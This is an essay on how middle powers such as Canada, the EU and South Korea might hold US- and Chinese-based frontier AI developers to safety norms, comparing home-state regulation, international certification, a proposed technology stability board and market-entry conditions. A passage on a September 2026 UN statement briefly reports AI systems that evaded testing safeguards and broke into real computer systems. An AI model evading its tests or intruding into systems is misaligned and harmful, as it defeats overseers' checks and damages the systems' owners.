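# How middle powers can hold frontier AI companies to norms when the companies are based in the United States and China

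## Home governments, host governments and the companies that build frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Nearly all such companies have their headquarters in the United States or China. People everywhere use the models, and people everywhere could suffer if a model helped a criminal to break into a hospital's network or make a biological weapon, but most governments have no direct authority over how the companies train, test and store them. Many of those governments would still like to hold the companies to norms. A norm is a shared expectation of conduct, whether or not a law requires it: that a developer will test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, say, or will guard the model's weights against theft. (The weights are the numbers that training produces; anyone who has them and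 enough computers can run the model.)

Suppose the Canadian government wants OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to withhold the model if the results are bad. OpenAI has its head office in San Francisco, and its staff, computers and model weights are largely in the United States. Canadian inspectors cannot enter that office, and a Canadian judge cannot stop a training run in a Texas data centre. While a model stays inside the company, there is also no sale in Canada for Canadian law to regulate. Ottawa can ask Washington to act, set conditions for selling in Canada, negotiate an agreement that lets government experts examine the models, or first try to acquire something that OpenAI or Washington needs. Each option has serious advocates.

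A company's home state is the country where it has its headquarters and whose government has direct legal authority over it. OpenAI's home state is the United States. Canada is a host state, a country where the company offers its product but is not based. Canada is also a middle power, a state with significant economic or diplomatic influence but a weaker position in AI than the United States or China.

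### Where the models, chips and money are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. By that measure, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap looks smaller on other measures. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), though a lead that small may still take months to close.

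Computing power is more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, leaving roughly 18% for the rest of the world. China's share depends on what is counted. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and estimates China's share at about an eighth of the world total, with a range from under a tenth to nearly a quarter. By either estimate, no third country comes close. The gap in private AI investment is wider still. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the 2025 totals at almost $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much of the investment that the state directs.

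Some frontier AI developers are based in other countries, including Mistral AI in France, Cohere in Canada, and several in South Korea, among them LG AI Research. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) credits the United States with 59 "notable" models in 2025 and China with 35, and South Korea's science ministry, quoted by Brookings, gives a figure of eight for South Korea. Such counts slightly overstate how close these other countries are to the frontier, because a model can qualify through citations or historical significance. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, scored about 147, and the original GPT-4, released two years before o3, scored 126. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* has since announced €3 billion of new funding at a valuation above €21 billion. Five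 American companies expect to make capital investments of more than $700 billion in 2026, about two hundred times Mistral's new funding. Mistral also depends on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft's money and customers, as Brookings points out, so it is partly exposed to decisions in Washington.

Google DeepMind is harder to assign to one country, because its head office is in London but its owner, Google, is based in California. Epoch AI lists the company's Gemini models under both countries, while Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's work as Google's when it ranks organisations. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on Epoch AI's index in late 2025 than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did, so the finding that all frontier models are American holds only if Gemini counts as American. Because the London offices and the people in them are under British jurisdiction, Parliament could in principle give inspectors the right to enter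 and to question the researchers. No other middle power has that authority over a laboratory of that rank. The authority would be limited, however, because Google controls the company from California, could move the work, and probably supplies most of the computers, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* presumes.

Those computers need not be in Google's home country either. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rent most of their computing power from such companies. A government with a large data centre on its territory therefore has authority over the building and its operator. This gives it some leverage, but an AI company renting computers there can move its training run elsewhere.

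### Who counts as a middle power

"Middle power" is an old diplomatic term with no agreed list of members. It became popular again in January 2026, when the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, warned in Davos that middle powers would end up "on the menu" if they were not "at the table". Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* names the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers in AI.

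Whether the EU counts as a middle power is disputed. It is not a state, and France and Germany would each appear on most lists of middle powers. Its AI capability is that of a middle power at best, but some 450 million people live under its product rules, which now include an AI Act. No other government outside the two home states can offer or withhold access to a market of that size. Even Brookings, which sharply criticizes Europe for confusing regulation with capability, accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. The bloc does not always move together. It joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, only in late June 2026, after France had at first opposed joining. But it does act as a single regulator of products, so it makes sense to include it here, although its successes are weak evidence of what Canada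 or South Korea could achieve alone.

### The legal grounds of authority

International lawyers separate the power to make a rule from the power to enforce it. For making rules, states rely mainly on three grounds.

- **Territory.** A state may regulate what happens within its borders, whoever does it. This covers a Chinese company's sales in Brazil as well as an American company's laboratory in London.
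- **Nationality.** A state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. A company's nationality normally follows from where it is incorporated or has its seat.
- **Effects.** A state may regulate conduct abroad that causes harm at home. An American appeals court gave the classic statement in 1945, in a case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, when it applied US competition law to agreements that foreign companies had made abroad in order to limit imports. The EU's highest court accepted a narrower version in 2017, in a case about the chipmaker Intel: the effects must be foreseeable, immediate and substantial.

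The third ground gives a host state's law extraterritorial reach, meaning that the law can apply to conduct or companies outside the state's borders. This ground is hard to apply to some AI cases. A model on sale in Japan that gives a Japanese user instructions for an attack has a clear effect there. But if a developer in California trains a model carelessly and keeps it in-house, the effect in Japan is a risk, perhaps a grave one, and a court would have to decide whether that risk is "immediate" or "substantial" enough.

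Territory limits a state's power to enforce its laws far more than its power to make them. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, which concerned a collision at sea between a French steamer and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice left states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but held that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without permission. A middle power can therefore pass a law about training runs in California, but it cannot send officials there to enforce it.

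### What each government can do

A home government can send inspectors into a company's laboratory, order a halt to training, impose duties on models that never leave the company, and restrict exports, all without another government's consent. These steps normally need a statute, which the government may lack or not want to use. Export controls can work quickly. In June 2026, a US directive led Anthropic to suspend its two strongest models for all users until the government lifted the controls. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) concludes that many countries can use the best models only for as long as the US government lets them.

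Some writers think this picture overstates the power of states. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, argues that private companies already hold the seats that middle powers want, and notes that Nvidia's market value is only slightly below Germany's yearly output. That comparison proves little about power, because it sets the value of a whole company against one year of a country's income. The June directive also counts against the argument, since Anthropic complied with it. The argument is stronger for other governments, because a company that must obey the United States may still be able to ignore Canada.

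A host state's main tools are fining a company, blocking its product and refusing to buy it. A fine works if the company has something to lose in the country, such as a subsidiary, a bank account or payments from customers. Otherwise, it may have little effect, because courts in the United States and many other countries generally do not enforce another government's penalties. European data-protection authorities have had this problem with Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company with no office in the EU. They have fined it about €90 million since 2022, and Clearview called the Dutch share unenforceable.

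Blocking a product requires less cooperation from the company, but it also deprives the host state's own firms and citizens of that product, and it does little against an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Refusing to buy is legally the simplest of the three, because a government needs no jurisdiction over a seller to choose a different one, as long as there is an acceptable alternative.

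### Commitment, checking and cost

Holding a company to a norm involves three tasks: getting a commitment from the company by law, contract or public promise; checking whether the company keeps it; and penalizing the company if it does not. A channel of influence can work well for one of these tasks and badly for another.

Commitments are the easiest of the three to obtain, since a company loses little by promising what it already does. Checking compliance is harder than it was a few years ago because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the parameter counts, training data size or training time of several of their largest systems. Stanford HAI found that developers had released no training code for 80 of 95 notable models in 2025. An outsider who wants to know how a company trained or tested a model mostly has to take its word or get access inside the company. A country that threatens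 a company with penalties may also face threats in return. Segal warns that the companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. Losing access would hurt a country whose hospitals and banks run on one American model more than a fine would hurt the company.

How hard the tasks are depends heavily on the kind of norm. Product norms concern what reaches the customer, such as which requests a model refuses, how a chatbot treats children, and what happens to users' data. A host state can test for these things by buying a subscription, and any breach takes place on its territory. Development norms concern what the company does before it releases a model, or without releasing one. They include securing the weights, testing a model before staff use it inside the company (internal deployment), and stopping a training run when warning signs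 appear. Customers see none of this, and the most worrying model may be one the company never sells.

A government can turn a norm about how models are developed into a condition of sale by refusing to admit any model whose developer skipped certain tests. Drug regulators already do something similar. The US Food and Drug Administration can inspect factories in India and China because it can bar drugs from any plant that refuses inspection. This depends on the manufacturer wanting to sell in the United States, and on the inspected plant being the one that makes the drug. The same method would give a government no obvious leverage over a model that a developer keeps for its own research, and governments of small markets would have less leverage than those of large ones.

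### Why rivalry makes it harder

Governments have long dealt with companies based abroad. Banking is the best-developed case. When a bank from one country opens branches in another, supervisors in the two countries divide the work under principles that the Basel Committee first set out in 1975. They share information because both countries stand to lose if the bank fails.

The two home states do not share that common interest in frontier AI, or at least they do not act as if they did. Each regards its developers as a strategic asset in a contest with the other. A government that believes it is seven months ahead will ask how much of that lead it would lose by accepting a foreign rule, and a company that dislikes the rule has an incentive to overestimate the loss. Compliance would also be hard to check. A foreign inspector would want to know how well an unreleased model can break into computer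 networks, but the home state's security services want to keep that information from their rival, and each additional government that has it could leak it.

The United States and China also press third countries to choose between them. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. In August Reuters reported on a draft US State Department letter, which Brookings describes in detail. The draft states that membership of Pax Silica is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not mention China, and the wording is broad enough to cover a scheme that middle powers might set up among themselves, including one to test American models. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. If the draft reflects American policy, middle powers that organise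 on their own risk a dispute with the home state of most frontier developers. They would also have some bargaining power, because Washington would care which declarations they sign.

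## The case for working through Washington and Beijing

Only a developer's home government can order it to test or secure a model that it never sells. Supporters of working through Washington and Beijing therefore argue that middle powers should bargain with those two governments and leave them to regulate the companies. Each would promise other governments to impose certain rules on its own developers, then write those rules into law and inspect the developers.

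The main advantage of working through the home governments is their legal reach, but there are others. A statute covers every developer in the country, including those with no customers abroad, so complying does not put a company at a disadvantage to domestic rivals. A company can also drop a promise to a foreign ministry much more easily than it can ignore a law at home. If the inspectors work for the home government, there is less reason to fear that a foreign official will take the company's secrets. The drawback is that a middle power no longer checks the company itself and instead has to judge whether another state is regulating properly.

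### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed answer to that problem is the four-step scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023).

1. A group of states founds an International AI Organization, which works out minimum safety standards with national regulators.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the job of enforcing them.
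3. The organization audits the state, looking at both the law and the regulator's capacity to enforce it. If the state passes, the organization certifies the whole jurisdiction. It does not certify companies or models.
4. Certified states restrict trade with uncertified ones. They bar products whose supply chains involve AI from those states, and they can also refuse to export advanced chips to them.

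The main model is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits governments, but it has no power over any airline. The US Federal Aviation Administration also checks whether foreign governments supervise their airlines properly, and limits the American business of airlines whose governments do not. After it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing routes to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, when Mexico regained its rating after reforming its aviation law and its regulator. Their government's failings had limited the airlines' business, which gave them a reason to lobby for a better regulator. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has also suggested that AI may eventually need a regime like aviation's (Lee 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations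 to gain trust*).

Trager and colleagues don't specify what the standards should contain, but they sketch one version based on licences. A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a level that GPT-4 probably exceeded about twentyfold, and would have to tell the regulator beforehand what data and hardware it planned to use. The developer itself would also need a licence, which would depend on its security and past conduct. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need licences too, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. A host state has trouble enforcing development norms like these. A small country without the staff to supervise its own AI companies could ask the international organization to monitor them on its behalf.

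International agreements often fail because no government wants the burden of punishing an offender. The paper therefore suggests making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Punishment would then be the default, and a government that wanted to spare the offender would have to make the political effort to prevent it. The paper acknowledges that the arrangement could collapse if one key market left.

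The United States and China would each supervise their own companies, so foreign inspectors would stay out of the laboratories. Setting the standards could still reveal some secrets. To choose a sensible computing threshold, the organization would need to know how efficient the latest algorithms are, and a developer that had just cut the cost of training tenfold would not want its rivals to find out. Trager and colleagues propose following the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets only a few staff see the intelligence that governments share with it. Even so, they expect the leading states to withhold some information.

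The comparison with aviation makes the scheme look better than it is, though. Mexico needed the American market far more than the United States needed Mexican airlines. In AI, the state whose conduct matters most is also the main supplier. If Washington declined to seek certification, the other members would have to bar American models, along with goods made with their help, which by now must include a lot of ordinary software. The EU might manage part of that, but Canada would mostly hurt itself.

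The 2023 paper also assumed that the advanced AI states had already begun to regulate development at home, but US regulation still consists largely of voluntary promises and unpassed bills. Trager and colleagues concede that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power, and suggest that a smaller group could start and expand later. But if neither home state belonged to the group, its members would in effect be setting conditions on market entry, without the advantage of home-state authority.

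### A stability board for technology

Canada's proposal would require much less of the states that join. At the G7 summit in June 2026, the leaders met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Cohere. *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a forum in which countries would set AI standards together. Mark Carney compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly wanted the United States to head any such body, and Carney reportedly said it could. By September the Canadian government was calling its idea a "technology stability board".

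The Financial Stability Board is an odd model for compelling companies, because it cannot compel anyone. The G20 governments set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. It brings together the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions (FSB, 2026), and its charter creates no legal obligations. Central banks, finance ministries and regulators agree on a standard by consensus, and each then puts it into national rules. The members review one another's progress and publish the results, so a government that lags has to explain itself to the others, and investors can see which country's banks are less safe.

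In 2015, for example, the board agreed that the world's largest banks should hold enough capital and special debt to absorb their own losses if they failed, without a taxpayer rescue. The US Federal Reserve adopted a rule requiring this in 2016 and the EU passed its version in 2019, while China's banks got several extra years. No government had to ratify a treaty. The method can also fail when countries have to turn an agreement into national rules. The Basel Committee, which works similarly, agreed on the last part of its post-crisis capital rules in 2017 and later set January 2023 as the starting date. American regulators did not even publish a proposal until July 2023.

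One strength of this method is that the officials who negotiate a standard also enforce it at home. That works in finance because every member already has a bank regulator with legal powers. A technology board would be short of such officials, at least until Congress creates an AI regulator.

Canada also seems to want the new board to examine AI models itself, whereas the Financial Stability Board leaves the examination of banks to national supervisors. Evan Solomon, the Canadian AI minister, has said that the new board would evaluate models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). This would require technical staff, secure computers and access to unreleased systems, which only the companies or their home governments could grant. A board that compared the findings of national safety institutes would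 be more like the Financial Stability Board and probably easier for Washington to accept.

As of December 2026, the board did not exist. Solomon had discussed it with other G20 countries in September and, a few days later, with G7 ministers on 22 September. When reporters asked him on 23 September whether Canada was taking a leadership role, his answer suggested that it was not. In November a group of European campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to back the board. *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that Solomon was still telling journalists on 3 December that governments needed to set something up very quickly.

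The financial board had meanwhile taken up the subject itself. In May Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief it on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). At the end of August the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, called on governments to support safe and responsible model release as a priority. An organisation with no legal powers had secured a briefing that most governments had not, which is some evidence for Carney's approach, although agreeing to give a briefing is much less than accepting a rule.

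### Appeals to the home states

Canada was also one of 20 countries, including Germany, Norway, Finland, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey, that issued a joint statement at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. They cited AI systems that had evaded testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems, and proposed that UN members explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The same day, President Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, as The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported.

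At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (AFP, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Participants also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but the summit's formal call to action was mainly about investment in AI capacity for poorer countries.

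Britain will preside over the G20 in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to use the presidency to develop a "new global code" for AI (Breese, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, 2026). The G20 is a promising forum for the code because the United States and China are both members. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports the plan but warns that Britain needs both countries' support.

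Britain's position is awkward because it would be asking others for powers it has not given itself. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models, controls on training and internal deployment, and a power to stop a developer. These gaps matter in practice because Google DeepMind has its head office in London. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said he will not pass a bill for the sake of it.

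The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the American midterm elections of November 2026, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. The European Commission had failed to persuade Trump of the need for a global pact, but now hoped that a weakened president would make one more likely, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw cooperation with Congress as a possible way into talks on worldwide rules, but warned that it would be slow. Her technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

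### What American law might require

Despite Trump's hostility to international control, his administration moved some way towards supervising developers at home during 2026. In June he used an executive order to ask developers to let government agencies test new models for 30 days before release. Compliance was voluntary, and some companies had reportedly lobbied against an earlier version with a longer testing period. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The commitment provides for independent audits and stronger internal controls, but it is still a form of self-regulation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

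In early December the White House and the companies agreed on deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has until 31 December to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models, and control standards and board reviews are due in January. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

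Congress could add the penalties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but they differ in how much of a company's internal operations they would regulate.

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a draft by three members of the House of Representatives, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release and before internal deployment. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government. The US safety institute, CAISI, could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight, which in effect would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.
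- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the verification.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent verifiers, but contains no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act would give middle powers most of what they could hope to get from Washington, including control over models that never go on sale. But it has only one Republican sponsor. Most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after passage, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. Trump could also veto any of the three bills, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override him.

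Hashim and colleagues describe the bills without mentioning a role for foreign regulators. A Canadian official would benefit from American testing only as any member of the public would, with no right to see the results or request a particular test. Such a role would be fairly easy to add. Drug and banking regulators exchange confidential findings with foreign counterparts, and a clause authorising the new American regulator to do the same would place little burden on the companies, provided that the foreign agency could keep the findings confidential. A middle power should ask for that clause while the bills are still drafts.

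### China's proposals

China's government is much more welcoming to international rules, at least in public. It put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a plan for building AI capacity in 2024 and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025 (Wong and Fedasiuk, *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, 2026). The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization followed in July 2026. It is based in Shanghai and is outside the UN system, though UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Its founders include Brazil and Indonesia as well as Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

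The organisation has an advantage over Canada's board because it already exists and its members include China, where some frontier developers are based. Brazil or Indonesia now has a regular forum in which to ask Beijing to require, for example, tests for dangerous abilities before a Chinese company publishes a model's weights. Beijing could impose such a duty, since its rules already require developers to register and undergo review before they offer a service to users. China also has a reason to listen, because it wants the organisation to look like an alternative to American leadership, and that would be harder if members left disappointed.

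The organisation's published purposes are so far general. Under its founding agreement it aims to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and the most concrete offer at the launch was 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. None of that obliges a Chinese developer to do anything. Wong and Fedasiuk write that Chinese regulators have so far treated model safety mainly as a matter of regime security. They want Washington to compete harder with Beijing for influence, which may colour their reading, but they have evidence for it. A safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank includes a category for "sensitive politics", which covers territorial sovereignty among other things. A middle power that asks Beijing for safer models may therefore get models with tighter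 restrictions on political subjects such as Taiwan.

### The talks between the two

The United States and China have also resumed their official dialogue on AI safety, which had been on hold since 2024. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to reopen it when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that, at a summit in Washington that month, the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American side calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial".

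The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, though neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It is unclear what the guardrails are or whether they would bind any company. Even so, six months of talks had moved the two governments from a suspended dialogue to a regular one with an incident channel, which is more than most observers would have predicted at the start of the year.

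### If the home states refuse, or settle matters between themselves

The most obvious objection to this approach is that it gives each home state a veto. If Washington refuses, as Trump did at the UN, a middle power that has put all its effort into persuading Washington has no alternative. If one home state refuses, the other also has an excuse to do the same, since neither wants to slow its own developers alone.

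Supporters can reply that an American refusal rarely lasts. Between June and December 2026, the same administration moved from a voluntary testing request to a signed accord with dates for outside audits, and Congress moved from vague concern to detailed bills. On this view, middle powers should have standards and institutions ready for when American politics shifts, much as Carney's colleagues in finance had a forum of regulators that the G20 could enlarge in 2009. The record supports the claim that refusals don't last better than it supports the case for preparing standards and institutions. Reports of incidents, anxious voters and the companies' own requests explain most of Washington's shift, and it is hard to find a step that it took because Ottawa or Brussels had asked.

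A deal between the two home states might be worse for middle powers than no deal. Washington and Beijing could define an "incident" as something that threatens one of them. They could agree to keep the strongest models away from everyone else, or settle for guardrails that protect military command systems but not hospitals in third countries. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an uncomfortable precedent. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of it to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Its inspections check the declarations of states without nuclear weapons and do not cover the arsenals of the two countries that drafted it.

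The other governments in Geneva did get changes to the text. Mexico pressed for commitments on disarmament and on access to civilian nuclear technology. Italy pressed for a limit on the treaty's duration, and the final text called for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it. The disarmament promise has been a disappointment, but many countries received civilian reactors and technical help. Supporters can also point out that a safety rule agreed by two governments protects people in every country if it makes the models safer, so people in Nairobi benefit from better-guarded weights in California whether or not Kenya took part in the talks.

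That reply is strong for catastrophic risks, which both home states have their own reasons to fear, but weak for harms that fall mainly on other countries. Middle powers would also still have a role. Chatham House suggests that Switzerland, Singapore and Britain could host back channels for a crisis in case official talks stall. Countries that provide the venue, the technical staff or the first draft of a standard usually have some influence over the result. They could use that influence to ask for notice of incidents that affect third countries, which Washington and Beijing could give through their shared channel without revealing how any model works.

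## The case for setting conditions on market entry

A government does not need permission from Washington or Beijing to decide what companies may sell on its own territory. A factory in Guangdong that exports toys to Germany has to meet European limits on lead or lose its German customers. Supporters of market-access conditions want to treat AI models the same way, by setting requirements a company must meet to offer its product lawfully in a country. In The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the lawyer Elisabetta Righini says, "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach".

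A condition on market entry may also protect people in other countries. If a company finds it cheaper to make one model that meets the rules of the strictest large market than to maintain two, customers in Kenya and Canada also get the safer version, without their governments having to act.

### How one market's rules spread

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) gave this process its name. In the de facto Brussels effect, companies follow EU rules in other countries because a single product suits them better. In the de jure effect, other governments write similar rules into their own law. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, produced both. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a count in which 58% of popular websites gave American users the GDPR's rights to erase their data and to take it elsewhere. It also reports that six countries,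 including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, had already adopted similar rules.

Most EU laws have no such effect. Bradford sets five conditions for the de facto form:

1. **Market size.** The market is too valuable for companies to abandon.
2. **Regulatory capacity.** The regulator has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
3. **Stringent rules.** The rules are stricter than those of other large markets. Otherwise companies would design their products for somebody else's rules.
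4. **Inelastic targets.** Whatever the rules apply to cannot easily move away. Investors can shift their money to another country, but shoppers mostly stay where they live.
5. **Non-divisibility.** Making a separate version for the regulated market is impossible or too expensive.

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote the first full application of this theory to AI, and changed it in several ways. They add that the industry must consist largely of multinational companies. EU chemicals rules spread widely because chemicals companies sell all over the world, while its rules for metals did not, because most metals companies sell within one region. They also turn non-divisibility into a comparison of costs. A company first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it then decides whether to sell the EU version elsewhere too, and it will do so when

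*R*₁ − *V*₁ > *R*₂ − *V*₂ − *F* − *D*

All the terms refer to business outside the EU. On the left, *R*₁ is the revenue from selling the EU version there, and *V*₁ is the extra compliance cost that grows with sales, such as hiring more human moderators. On the right, *R*₂ and *V*₂ are the same quantities for a version that ignores the EU rules, *F* is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with that version, and *D* is the cost of maintaining two products. The fixed cost of meeting the EU's rules does not appear because a company that has decided to stay in the EU market must pay it either way.

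### Does AI meet the conditions?

The EU's market is big enough. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated its share of the world AI market at about 20% based on spending on AI, 22% based on its share of software sales, and 15% based on its share of world output. The figures date from around 2021, before ChatGPT, but the EU is still one of the largest markets and a handful of multinationals still dominate the industry. Canada and South Korea each produce around 2% of world output or less, so neither has a big enough market alone.

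European rules are also still stricter than American ones, as the two authors expected. That could change if Congress passes the SAFE AI Act. Developers would then build their models to American standards, and few European supporters of AI safety would object.

The EU's capacity to enforce the AI Act is more doubtful. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the unit responsible for the most advanced of these models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain to have at least 160 staff on this work by 2030. The AI Act has one enforcement advantage over the GDPR, because the Commission can impose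 the fines itself. Many GDPR cases against large technology companies go to Ireland, where the companies have their European headquarters, and an Irish civil-liberties group found in 2021 that 98% of the major cases referred there were unresolved.

European consumers will not move abroad to get a better chatbot, but businesses have more choice. A German bank could have its Singapore office do some of the work with a model that is unavailable in Frankfurt. AI companies can also launch elsewhere first and come to Europe later, a possibility that Siegmann and Anderljung raised in 2022.

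Divisibility is the hardest condition to judge, because a company can treat Europe differently in several ways, at very different prices.

- **Blocking** a region is cheap. The company checks the customer's internet address or billing country, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected a good-faith effort of that kind to satisfy regulators. Some Europeans would get round it with software that disguises their location.
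- **Delaying** a release requires hardly any engineering. The cost is the lost sales, which matter more when a newer model will replace this one within months.
- **Changing the product** around the model is also cheap. In 2019 Tesla used a software update to reduce what its Autopilot could do in Europe and left cars elsewhere alone. An AI company can likewise add a notice, a filter or a stricter set of refusals for European users.
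- **Changing the training** is expensive. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", because the two versions separate near the start of development and the company has to pay for much of the work twice. They put the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at about $4.6 million, which a large company could perhaps have paid twice. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, by Sam Altman's account.

Although the first three options suggest that AI fails Bradford's fifth condition, the norms that matter most for catastrophic risk are often hard to apply in only one market. If a developer tests whether its model can help make a biological weapon, the result holds in every market. If it protects the copy of the weights in a Dublin data centre but leaves the Californian copy exposed, a thief can still steal the model. So a company can keep a model out of Europe with little technical effort, but once it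 decides to sell there, much of the required safety work covers the model everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung add that if European monitoring reveals a fault, an American court may ask why the company did not fix it at home as well. They admit that this legal risk could instead lead a cautious company to keep its European product separate.

Conditions on market entry are weakest where they rely on filters and refusals, because a company can limit these to one market. It could run a test that the EU requires, find that its model has a dangerous ability, and block that ability only for European users. People in other countries would benefit from the test only if the company or its home government acted on the result.

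### What the critics add

Alex Engler of Brookings argued in 2022 that the Act would have only a limited Brussels effect, concentrated in products such as LinkedIn, whose job-matching algorithms serve many countries from one platform. His view is closer to Siegmann and Anderljung's than it seems, since they also expected little spread for most of the uses the draft Act called high-risk. Many of those uses, such as border control and the courts, are government work, and others, such as credit scoring, already differ from country to country.

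Other critics doubt the de jure form. Almada, in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, expects the Act to be influential, though perhaps less so than the GDPR, because it depends on institutions that only the EU has and its details reflect compromises between European political interests. A government in Seoul or Brasília that copied the text would have neither the Commission to enforce it nor the European bodies that write the technical standards. Almada and Radu think the Act will spread, but argue that a law modelled on product-safety rules gives only limited protection to fundamental rights, so countries that copy the text may not get the values the EU wanted to export. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* questions whether the theory fits the Act at all, and proposes a model in which regulators in different countries learn from one another while much of the detail is still unsettled.

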